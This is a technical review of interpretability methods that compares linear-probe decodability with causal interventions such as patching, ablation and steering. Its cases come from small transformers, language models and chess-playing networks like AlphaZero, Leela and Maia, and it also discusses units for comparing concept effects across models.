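Changing a review's description of the food from bad to good changes both copies and raises the prediction by 1.9 stars. Setting a to 0 in the good review changes nothing, because b is still 1. Copying a from the good review into the bad one also raises the prediction by 1.9 stars. So when editing the text has an effect of 1.9 stars, the measured effect of the same internal representation can be 0 or 1.9, depending on which review the researchers start from.

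## Where decodability and causal effect disagree

To check whether probe scores and causal effects agree, researchers need to measure both at the same place in the same network. A concept may turn out to be readable and used, readable but unused, hard to read but used, or neither readable nor used.

### A counting network with all four cases

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found all four in a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from that token. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer model to count black squares and rectangles, up to ten per image, until it made no errors.

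Linear probes then predicted the count from a single token. To measure causal effect, Huang and Chang removed one object from an image of two to make a second version. They copied activations from one version to the other, layer by layer, and measured the log odds of "2" over "1". They checked the pattern on 20 pairs of images with different counts.

| Case | Tokens and layers | Probe accuracy | Effect of copying |
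|---|---|---|---|
| Readable and used | CLS, final layers | about 90% or more | answer switches |
| Readable and unused | objects, final layers | above 90% | answer stays |
| Hard to read but used | objects, middle layers | much lower | answer switches |
| Neither | CLS, early layers | low | answer stays |

In the final layers, the object tokens hold a copy of the count that the model doesn't use. After the last attention layer, no information can pass from the object tokens to CLS, so changing those tokens can't change the answer, however accurately a probe decodes the count from them.

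In the middle layers, copying the square's activation changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though both versions of the image contain the same square. So the activation contained something about the rest of the image, possibly only a rough count. When Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's activation from a three-object image into a one-object image, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3.

The two measurements also require different amounts of detail. The probe had to choose among ten counts, while the main patching experiments only compared 1 with 2. Patching an activation that only separates "one" from "several" could switch the answer, even if a probe on that activation scored poorly. The probe also reads a single token, while CLS can combine information from many.

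A probe can read the count from CLS in the middle layers with over 90% accuracy, but copying CLS there doesn't change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information into CLS in those layers. If so, the object tokens can restore the original count after the patch, and it is too strong to call the count in CLS "unused".

### Information that an earlier layer has consumed

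In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on balanced brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model needs the type of the most recent unclosed bracket, known as the top of the stack. Sharma and colleagues also probed for depth, the number of open brackets, and for the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure. The table shows how much accuracy fell on closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners.

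| Intervention | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Mask attention to the top of the stack | 96.7 |
| Mask attention to a random position | 1.4 |
| Ablate the depth direction | 0 |
| Ablate two distance directions | 0 |
| Ablate two random directions | 19.7 |

Depth is a better example than distance of a readable concept without an effect. On the harder versions of the task, probes explained 71% to 89% of the variance in depth. Distance was barely readable. The distance probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the true values, but a larger squared error than always guessing the average.

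The comparison with the top of the stack is not entirely fair, because masking attention blocks all information from a position, while ablation removes only a few directions. A probe could also read the top of the stack from the residual stream with 100% accuracy, but ablating the probe's direction did far less damage than masking attention. Part of the contrast therefore comes from the type of intervention rather than the concept.

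The location of a direction also matters. Sharma and colleagues took the depth and distance directions from the output of the last layer, after all attention has been computed. When they removed the corresponding directions from the queries and keys that determine attention, the share of attention on the top of the stack fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They conclude that attention probably uses this information earlier. But they report no random-direction control for that test, and removing eight random directions from the residual stream lowered accuracy by 48.5 points, so the drop in attention may not be specific to depth and distance.

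An ablation can also have no effect because it doesn't remove the concept. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained five types of small network on parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd) and on keeping track of a series of permutations. Ablating the probe's direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, as if the networks didn't use the information. But new probes trained on the ablated activations were as accurate as the original ones.

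Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 of the 128 directions. In nine of the ten combinations of network and task, this destroyed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance, while removing the same number of random directions destroyed at most 4%. The random control doesn't match the size of the change INLP makes, and amnesic probing has the same weakness. Still, the results show that ablating one direction can make a used concept look unused. Training one new probe after the ablation would reveal the problem.

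An intervention can have little effect even when the network uses the variable it targets. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of puzzle-solving networks, ablating probe directions did about as much damage as ablating random directions and much less than changing a whole internal state. The networks might not use the variables the probes decoded, or the variables might have survived the ablation. Steering can fail in a similar way. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering at one layer faded within a few layers, but the effect of steering at a range of layers lasted until the output.

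### Information that a linear probe can't read

A network can use a concept that linear probes miss if it encodes the concept non-linearly. Suppose two coordinates are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept is whether they match. The activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when they match, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when they don't. Both classes average (0, 0), so by the theorem behind LEACE, a linear probe can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. But a later layer can compute |h₁ + h₂|, which is 2 for a match and 0 otherwise. If researchers set h₁ to zero, the result is always 1, and the network can only guess whether the coordinates matched.

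Good examples in language models are harder to find. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2 2B, a non-linear probe detected one family of concepts at layer 5 with 0.91 accuracy, while a linear measure reached only 0.60, and not until layer 20. The linear measure applies the model's output matrix to earlier activations, so it can also miss concepts that the model stores linearly in other directions. A learned correction for this let the linear measure detect the concepts two to five layers earlier but didn't close the gap. The comparison also doesn't show whether the model uses the information at layer 5.

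After Jiang removed 23 directions from the last layer of one network, a new linear probe for parity scored 51.4%, barely above chance, yet the network solved the task as well as before. The network must have used information that the probe couldn't detect, either because the information was encoded non-linearly or because the signal was too small for the probe's training procedure to find.

### The right answer on trials the model gets wrong

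A model can also encode the right answer and give a wrong one. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, call this a procedural hallucination when the prompt contains the answer. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and later KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and then asks for KEY1. The filler repeats the competing answer 12 times. There are about 50 possible answers, so guessing is right about 2% of the time.

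With 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered 20% of trials correctly. In 64% of its errors, it gave one of the other possible answers. On those trials, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right answer with .739 accuracy, compared with .083 for a probe halfway through the network. The .739 comes from the most favorable of four settings, and the other three gave .124 to .390.

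Karim and colleagues convert accuracies into nats of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For M equally likely answers and an error rate of ε, the information that a choice carries about the right answer is at least

ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1)

where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε). With 50 answers, the maximum is ln 50, or 3.91 nats. The model ranked the right answer above the other 49 on 25.5% of all trials, which gives at least 0.45 nats. Putting the probe's .739 into the same formula gives 2.32 nats, which makes it look as though the model used only a fifth of the information it had.

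The two figures aren't comparable, because the 0.45 covers all trials and the 2.32 covers only errors, on which the possible answers may no longer be equally likely. Karim and colleagues therefore call the larger figure a proxy instead of a bound. The 0.45 is also a lower bound, and the true value could be much higher. For example, a model that always named the answer alphabetically after the right one would get every question wrong. Its choices would still carry the full 3.91 nats, but the formula would give only 0.02.

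A wrong answer doesn't show that the output has lost the information either. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give a counterexample in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Let the right answer Z be 0 or 1, and let the last activation equal Z. The logit for answer 0 is always 0, and the logit for answer 1 is Z − 2, which is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1. The model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on the activation recovers Z on every error, but so does a probe on the logits.

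They ran this comparison on Pythia-1.4B with a similar task. On 193 trials that the fully trained model got wrong, a probe on the last activation was right 14.0% of the time, and a probe on the logits of the possible answers was right 18.1% of the time. They found no evidence that the activation contained information missing from the logits. But with only 20 training examples per answer, both probes were poor, so the test could have missed a difference.

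Even a correct conversion would measure only how much someone could learn about the answer, so it would not be comparable to a loss delta, although both are in nats.

Karim and colleagues got causal evidence by patching activations from prompts with random filler into prompts that repeated the competing answer. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, patching the attention output of layer 33 raised the log odds of the right answer over its competitor by 3.44. Patching the last layer's MLP output lowered them by 3.30. They conclude that late attention restores the right answer and late MLPs corrupt it.

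The attention result supports the idea that the model sometimes fails to route available information to its output. The MLP result may have another explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers normally make a model's preferred answer less likely. An MLP output from a run that favors the right answer could make that answer less likely in any run, without having caused the original error.

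*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a similar gap in yes/no questions. When the evidence in a prompt contradicted common sense, a readout of the hidden state matched the evidence better than the model's answer did. The direction used for the readout did not act as a switch for the answer, so the output may not depend on it.

### Readability and causal effect during training

If a network has to form a representation before it can learn to use it, concepts should become decodable earlier in training than they become causally effective. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for this delay in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. The models were tested on four types of task involving simple contrasts between answers. From step 1,000 onward, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model. Steering along the probe's direction had no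 significant effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. In the other five, steering made the right answer less likely in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and more likely in one.

Xun concludes that models become readable before they become steerable, but the experiments could not measure a delay between the two. The probes were already near their maximum at the first step tested, so the results don't show when the models became readable. Steering had no significant effect in any of the fully trained models, so there is no later point to measure to. Both of Xun's preregistered hypotheses were indeterminate.

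The size of the intervention relative to the activations also changed during training. In the largest model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, while the standard intervention had a length of 1, so it went from 26 times the typical size to less than half of it. Xun also tried other strengths and found no effect where the standard one had none.

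Ravulapalli and Chadha used a much stronger and more specific push in the same family of models and found large effects. They gave the model six pairs of items and asked for the partner of one item. When the model answered wrongly, they pushed its activation away from that answer and toward another, by half the activation's length. The table gives the share of Pythia-1.4B's errors that this corrected.

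| Training step | Toward the right answer | Toward the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |

By step 8,000, the model already responded strongly when the researchers supplied the right answer. The later growth in the middle column may therefore come mostly from probes identifying the right answer more often. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, however, the effectiveness of pushes toward the right answer also rose from 46% to 87% over the same period. The layer varied between training steps, so this comparison is less certain.

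In a separate analysis, Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether probe accuracy started to rise before the model's own accuracy did. They estimated that the model's accuracy started to rise after 15% more training steps than probe accuracy, but the interval ran from 21% fewer to 63% more, so they found no reliable difference. In Wang and colleagues' study of gradients, the order depended on how they defined the onset. The evidence so far doesn't establish that information generally becomes readable before the model uses it.

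### Cases of agreement and how common mismatch is

Grammatical number in BERT is an older example of a concept that can be decoded and that the model uses. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), researchers erased number information at the position of the noun or the masked verb, then tested whether BERT still chose the right verb form. The more number information the erasure removed from later layers, the more BERT's performance dropped.

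According to the review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Hao and Linzen (2023) found that the information about grammatical number that BERT uses is at the subject in early layers, spread over several positions in middle layers, and at the verb in late layers. Researchers who intervened only at the subject in a late layer could wrongly conclude that BERT doesn't use this information.

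Decodability and causal effect also disagree for relative clauses. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), probes could decode at every layer whether a word was inside a relative clause, but interventions had the expected effect only in the middle layers. Pushing the activation toward "inside a clause" at layer 7 raised the probability of an agreement error by 14 percentage points. The opposite push lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error.

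Decodability and causal effect also agree in some newer studies. Sharma and colleagues trained four small transformers on subject-verb agreement, and probes read the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy. When the researchers masked attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer, three of the models fell to chance accuracy. The fourth also passed the information through its first layer and failed when they masked attention in both layers. Barez and colleagues cite studies by Marks and Tegmark and by Li and colleagues in which interventions confirmed directions that probes had found.

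These examples can't be used to estimate how often probes and interventions disagree, because researchers and journals select what to publish. Suppose they disagree in 20 of 100 experiments. If researchers publish 80% of the disagreements, because they are surprising, and 20% of the agreements, readers will see 16 of each and conclude that mismatch occurs half the time. Several of the studies here have the mismatch in their titles. Selection can also make mismatch look rarer than it is, since a paper that presents a new steering method is more likely to include the concepts for which steering worked.

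The rate also depends on which concepts researchers test. Tense is of little use for rating reviews, so testing a review-rating model for a long list of grammatical properties would turn up many readable but unused concepts. Researchers would find few if they tested only properties that the task requires. For a useful estimate, they would need to fix the list in advance and publish both measurements for every concept on it. Elazar and colleagues came close on a small scale with six properties in BERT, where phrase boundaries showed the clearest mismatch between the two measurements.

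## Chess networks: concept effects in evaluation scores and moves

Chess players had ways to score positions, moves and each other long before researchers studied the internals of chess networks. Programs can also detect pins and threats from the board, which gives researchers exact labels for many concepts. Chess is therefore a good domain for comparing the units used to measure a concept's effect.

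### Centipawns, win probability and Elo

A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. Engines usually give evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so a score of +100 means one side is about a pawn better off. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) explains that the score combines material with king safety, piece activity and other features, so a side can be at +100 without having an extra pawn.

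The chess site Lichess converts centipawns into a chance of winning with a logistic curve:

win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

Each 100 centipawns therefore adds 0.368 to the log odds of winning. Losing 300 centipawns from an even position lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 25%, while the same loss from +1,000 lowers it only from 97.5% to 92.9%.

The constant in the formula comes from games between players rated about 2300, and other players turn advantages into wins at different rates. The developers of Stockfish, a leading engine, define +100 as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine. Nearly all the other games are draws, so if a draw counts as half a win, the expected score is about 75%. The Lichess curve gives 59% for the same evaluation.

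The scale also changes between versions of the same engine. An update on September 1, 2026, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), rescaled Stockfish's scores without changing its play, so a concept effect of 78 centipawns would now be reported as about 100. According to notes from the University at Buffalo, an engine's scores don't have to follow a logistic curve, because the engine can rescale them in any way that keeps the moves in the same order. Effects in centipawns are therefore only comparable if researchers name the engine and version.

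Elo ratings measure players instead of positions. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of 76%. Ratings depend on the opponents. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), one network reached a Lichess rating of 2299 against bots and 2895 against humans.

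### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network has two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each move, and the value predicts the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The full program uses both to guide a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies the network without the search.

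The researchers trained linear probes for chess concepts on each of the network's 20 blocks at many points in training. Some of the concepts, such as king safety and mobility, came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves, including forks and pins. From step 64,000 of the million training steps onward, a probe halfway through the network explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish 8's total score. Threats and material imbalance were easiest to read in early blocks and much harder in later ones, perhaps because the network uses them in intermediate steps and then discards them.

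The probe's largest errors show that it also responded to something else. In all 12 extreme cases where it was too favorable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for such captures, because Stockfish can leave them to its search.

To relate the concepts to the network's output, McGrath and colleagues predicted the value v from the concepts:

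v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is the amount of one concept in the position, and each w is its fitted weight. The function tanh compresses any number into the range from −1 to 1. In one version, the concepts were the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 steps, the weights were close to the piece values given in chess books. In another version, with six broader concepts, material began to predict the value at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility began to do so at about 32,000.

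These weights can be interpreted on the task's own scale. If we convert the value v into an expected score s = (1 + v)/2, the sum inside tanh is half the log odds, ½ ln(s/(1 − s)). With a weight of 0.1, one more unit of the concept goes with a rise in value from 0 to 0.10 in an even position, but only from 0.90 to 0.917 in a nearly won one.

The weights are still correlations, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a network computes its value from mobility alone. A side with an extra rook usually has more possible moves, so a regression on material would give rooks a positive weight, and adding mobility to the regression would remove that weight. Stockfish's code and the researchers' own code also calculated the concept amounts from the board, so a concept could get a large weight even if the network never represents it.

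Intervening is hard because chess concepts depend on one another. A piece is in an absolute pin when moving it off the line between its king and an enemy bishop, rook or queen would expose the king to check. In McGrath and colleagues' example, moving a pinned queen out of danger would put its king in check, so an edit to the board can't change whether the queen can be captured without changing something else. The alternative is to edit the network's activations.

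### Pins in a network that plays without search

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) edits activations in this way in the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues, which has 270 million parameters. Given a position and a possible move, the network predicts the win probability that Stockfish 16 would assign to the move. Its prediction is a probability distribution over 128 equal ranges, or buckets, each about 0.8 percentage points wide. To play, the network scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest average win probability.

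A linear probe detected absolute pins well and clearly outperformed probes trained on raw piece positions, an untrained network's activations, or random labels. The researchers then patched activations along the difference between the mean activations for positions with and without a pin, which changed the network's value predictions. The results so far suggest that the network represents pins and uses them to evaluate positions.

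Two further tests weaken that conclusion. The first used a placebo direction for a broader concept, whether the king is in line with an enemy bishop, rook or queen. The placebo was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction, but it changed the value output more when applied at the same size. The effect of the pin direction therefore isn't good evidence that the network's evaluation depends on pins in particular.

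Pins may still have an effect of their own despite the placebo result. Every absolute pin involves this kind of alignment, so the placebo concept is related to pins and may be useful to the network. A step of the same size can also be a stronger intervention along a direction in which activations naturally vary less. A more specific test would check whether adding the pin direction mainly lowers the value of moves that depend on the pinned piece.

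The second test scored all the legal moves again after the patch. The recommended move rarely changed, although the predicted bucket changed much more often. This may be partly because the buckets are so narrow that a shift of less than a percentage point can change the bucket. It may also be because the choice of move depends only on differences between the moves' win probabilities. If three moves have win probabilities of 62%, 58% and 40%, and a patch lowers each by 10 points, every bucket changes but the first move is still the best.

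In both this network and a version with 9 million parameters, the probe was most accurate at one layer and patching had its largest effect at another. Researchers who choose a layer by its probe score could therefore miss the largest effects. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), an earlier study of the same network, assumes that if a model truly understands a concept, some direction should separate positions with the concept from positions without it. Pins pass that test, but passing it gives little information about which moves the network recommends.

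Even causal evidence can lead to the wrong label for a component. *fork around and find out part 2 one head does the summing* used ablations in Maia-3, a network that imitates human players, to link the decodability of knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, to a single attention head. The sequel, *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight*, showed with specially designed tests that the head mostly suppresses pointless knight moves, and called the earlier interpretation spurious.

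### Look-ahead in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network in Leela Chess Zero considers future moves even when it plays without search. Leela is an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, and the version they studied uses a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not.

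Each side's turn counts as a move, so the third move is the player's next one after the opponent's reply. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

For the patching experiment, they made small changes to the board that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed board into the run on the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. As a control, they took the largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle, and even that averaged only 0.55.

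They also found that one attention head often passes the information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the attention weight between those squares to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

Here, probing and patching both indicate that the network represents the third move and uses it. But a fall of 1.88 in log odds doesn't show how often the network would play something else, because that depends on how strongly it initially preferred the right move. The experiment also used only puzzles that the network solved, so it couldn't show whether look-ahead always determines the move.

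### Puzzles the network solves and then gets wrong

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network on puzzles it fails to solve. They used a version of the logit lens, which shows the moves a network would choose if the layers after a given point added nothing. In 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, the lens showed the right move at an intermediate layer, but the network's final output was a different move.

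The network still used look-ahead on these puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and patching gave a similar pattern with somewhat smaller effects. Zeroing the same attention weight also lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. A concept can therefore strongly affect the log odds of a move the network doesn't play.

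The value output didn't match the chosen move either. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network gave a higher win probability to the position after the right move than to the position after the move it chose. Correcting only the value output wouldn't help in these puzzles, since it already ranked the right move higher.

To find out what had overridden the right moves, Sandmann and colleagues measured which concepts each layer's preferred moves would increase. For a concept c, the preference is

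Σ p(m) × [c(after move m) − c(before)]

where p(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and Stockfish 8's evaluation terms supply c in centipawns. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 centipawns and 30% to one that worsens it by 10, its preference for king safety is 14 − 3 = 11 centipawns. Early and middle layers favored attacking moves, while late layers increasingly favored protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

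This measure describes the moves themselves and doesn't need a probe. It doesn't show that the network chooses them for safety, because a move that protects the king usually does other things too. Sandmann and colleagues therefore steered the network against these preferences, using the gradient of each preference as the direction. Giving less weight to the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best, raising the share of 10,000 general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The best single steering strength solved 519 puzzles that the network had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. On the separate set of forgotten puzzles, it recovered 71.7%.

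These results are good evidence that the network's caution contributes to the errors. Steering along random directions helped much less, but the effect is only partly specific, because steering against other concepts also beat random directions, though less consistently. The best setting solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles also favor aggression, because the winning move is often a sacrifice.

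A higher puzzle score doesn't necessarily mean better chess. The researchers played versions of the network that stopped at different layers against each other. The version without the last layer had an Elo rating of 1670, about 600 points below the full network's 2268. Yet most of the forgotten puzzles go wrong in that last layer, since 63.4% of them were still solved just before its final MLP step.

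Whether the error matters also depends on how people use the network. With enough search, the full engine found the right moves in forgotten puzzles, although the search took more computation because of the last layer.

### Weak play with readable concepts

Maia-2, a predecessor of Maia-3, predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) selected more than a million positions in which the network blundered at its lowest rating setting and found the best move at its highest. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. Probes for 172 concepts averaged about 96% accuracy, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point between rating settings.

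The researchers then tried to improve the weak play by steering with SAE features related to the relevant concepts and by retraining the output layer to give the best move.

| Measure | Original | Random steering | Feature steering | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move found, ratings below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| Blunder rate | 52.5% | 47.3% | 32.1% | 8.0% |
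| Centipawns lost per move | 225 | 207 | 161 | 62 |
| Win probability lost per move (points) | 15.0 | 13.5 | 9.4 | 2.6 |

The last column is closer to a probe score than to a causal result, because the output layer is linear and retraining it on fixed activations amounts to training a linear probe to predict the best move. The 82.8% shows that the information needed for the best move was available at low ratings. Jiao and colleagues say that this result doesn't show where the original network adjusts its play to the rating.

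Feature steering changes the activations but keeps the original output layer, so it is better evidence of how the network uses the concepts. It improved play by 64 centipawns per move, compared with 18 for random steering. The test used positions where the network was known to have a better move available, so the improvement would probably be smaller in ordinary games.

### Dividing a score among the pieces

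Another way to explain an evaluation is to divide it among the pieces on the board. Suppose an engine gives White +120 centipawns, and the score drops to −200 when someone removes a white knight. This method then assigns 320 centipawns to the knight. McGrath and colleagues review related methods that produce saliency maps highlighting the pieces most important to a chosen move.

These methods are causal and use the task's own unit, as edits to a restaurant review do, but they measure the effect of changing the input, not the effect of an internal concept. If a neural network and a handwritten formula produced the same scores, the methods would give the knight the same credit in both, even if only one of them represented pins or king safety. Removing a piece also changes several concepts at once. If the knight is pinned, removing it exposes its king to check, so the 320 centipawns include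 that danger as well as the lost knight.

### Matching the unit to the claim

The table shows what researchers can conclude when an intervention on a concept changes each measure and suitable controls don't.

| Unit | Supported claim | Remaining question |
|---|---|---|
| Value, in centipawns or win probability | The concept affects how the network judges positions | Does it affect the moves? |
| Log odds of a move | It makes the network favor that move more or less | Does the network play a different move? |
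| Chosen move | It affects decisions in the tested positions | Are the new moves better or worse? |
| Centipawns or win probability lost per move | It affects the quality of those decisions | Does this change the results of games? |
| Elo | It affects playing strength against the tested opponents | Which positions account for the difference? |

Elo is the most meaningful of these measures to a player, but the hardest to connect to a concept. McGrath and colleagues had AlphaZero's network from step 64,000 play the one from step 32,000, with both using search. In games from tactical openings, the later network was 365 Elo points stronger. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and coauthor of the study, looked at a sample of games between the two and thought the main difference was in their understanding of king safety. King safety had also begun to predict the network's value output at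 around step 32,000. But training changed the whole network between those steps, so we can't tell how many of the 365 points came from king safety.

To measure how a concept affects playing strength, researchers could edit it throughout a game and have the edited network play the original. They would need to run the same match with random and placebo directions, because almost any damage to the network lowers its Elo rating. They would also need many games, because a loss of 10 Elo points only lowers the expected score from 50% to 48.6%. Without draws, it takes about 4,800 games for that difference to be twice its standard error.

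## Comparing concept effects across models

Removing a concept can affect two models differently even if they depend on it equally, because models differ in other ways that affect the measurement. For example, if removing a concept lowers the log odds of the right answer by 2 in model A and by 1 in model B, the concept doesn't necessarily matter twice as much in A.

| Difference between the models | Common remedy |
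|---|---|
| Scale of the logits | Share of the total effect |
| Tokenizer | Loss in bits per byte |
| Starting score near a floor or ceiling | Change from a matched baseline |
| Size of the activations | Strength relative to the typical activation norm |
| Number of layers | Dose needed for a fixed change in behavior, at a comparable layer |
| Quality of the concept direction | Standardized effect size |

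### Logits on different scales

Suppose model B's logits are always double model A's, so the two models always prefer the same answer. Replacing the whole input changes the log odds by 4 in A and by 8 in B. The table shows the effect of removing one concept.

| Unit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds of the right answer | 2 → 1 | 4 → 2 |
| Probability of the right answer | 88.1% → 73.1% | 98.2% → 88.1% |
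| Share of the total effect | 25% | 25% |

The concept has twice as large an effect in model B as in model A if we measure log odds, two thirds as large if we measure probability, and the same effect if we divide the change in log odds by the total effect. Dividing cancels any constant factor in the logits.

However, the share does not show how strongly each model responds overall. Before any intervention, 11.9% of answers sampled from A are wrong, compared with 1.8% from B, so the difference in scale matters to someone using the models. The share is also unstable when the total effect is small, so Tanyel and Ayvaz kept only combinations of task and model in which the total effect was reliably above zero. In a comparison between models, such a filter can drop the weaker models from the harder tasks.

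### Different tokenizers

Suppose an intervention raises the loss by 0.10 nats per token in both models, but A's tokens average 4 bytes of text and B's average 3. A text of 12,000 bytes has 3,000 tokens in A and 4,000 in B, so the total damage is 300 nats in A and 400 in B. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the usual conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (nats per token) / ln 2

The loss of 0.10 nats per token is 0.144 bits per token, or 0.036 bits per byte in A and 0.048 in B, a third more.

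Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers say it doesn't. Schaeffer and Koyejo show this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) by scoring untrained models that give every token the same probability. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best. Two published tokenizers with the same vocabulary size of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

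This head start is much larger than the effects in the example, but it mostly isn't a problem for loss deltas. A loss delta compares the same model's loss before and after an intervention, so anything the tokenizer adds equally to both cancels out. Dividing the delta by the model's total loss brings the head start back.

A more serious problem is that much of the loss may be unrelated to the task. For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on the right answer into a format term, which falls as the model becomes more likely to give one of the listed options, and a decision term, which falls as it becomes more likely to choose the right one among them. Accuracy depends only on the decision term. They compared 49 released models with various tokenizers on four benchmarks, using two sets of models and two ways of scoring. In all 16 comparisons, the format term accounted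 for more than half of the differences in bits per byte. So if an ablation makes model A more likely to answer in a full sentence instead of with a letter, A's loss can rise more than model B's even if A still prefers the same option. Researchers can report the decision term separately, but they can't compute it exactly for open-ended answers, because too many different texts express the same answer.

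Bytes aren't a neutral unit between languages either. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that the same content can take different numbers of bytes in different scripts. In UTF-8, Russian letters take two bytes each and English letters take one, so equal damage per sentence looks smaller per byte in Russian. Comparing total loss on translated sentences would be fairer.

### Scores near a floor or ceiling

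If deleting a concept lowers accuracy on two-option questions from 95% to 90% in model A and from 60% to 55% in model B, both models lose 5 percentage points, but A loses a ninth of its advantage over guessing while B loses half.

A floor can also hide differences between steering strengths. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), steering reduced the average count of one behavior from 1.04 to 0.02 at a strength of 3 and to zero at a strength of 5, so doubling the strength to 10 couldn't reduce it further. In a second model that started with an average count of 3, the count could fall almost three times as far.

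One remedy is to match the baselines, for example by keeping, for each model, only the prompts on which it starts with log odds between 0.5 and 1.5. This discards data, and the prompts kept for model A may be harder than those kept for model B. Keeping only prompts that qualify in both models avoids this mismatch but may leave very few. Some prompts also qualify only by luck, and their scores would drift back toward their usual values without any intervention. Researchers can therefore select prompts using one wording and measure the effect using another.

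### Activations of different size

Raw steering strengths are a poor basis for comparing models. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of tense and aspect, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed strengths of 5 to 25, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needed 100 to 250. The paper attributes the gap to Qwen's larger activations. Someone who steered both models at 25 could have concluded that only Llama used the concept.

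*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead sets the strength as a fraction α of the activation's own length:

h̃ = h + α‖h‖v

where v has length 1. An α of 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as the activation, in any model and at any layer. However, this works only for methods that add a vector. A method that rotates the activation has an angle instead of a strength, and there is no obvious exchange rate between the two.

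Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* how raw units can help create a false trend. They steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters toward concepts such as Paris. With a conventional set-up, the effect rose steadily with model size, which made larger models look easier to steer. But the length of the raw vector they added ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size.

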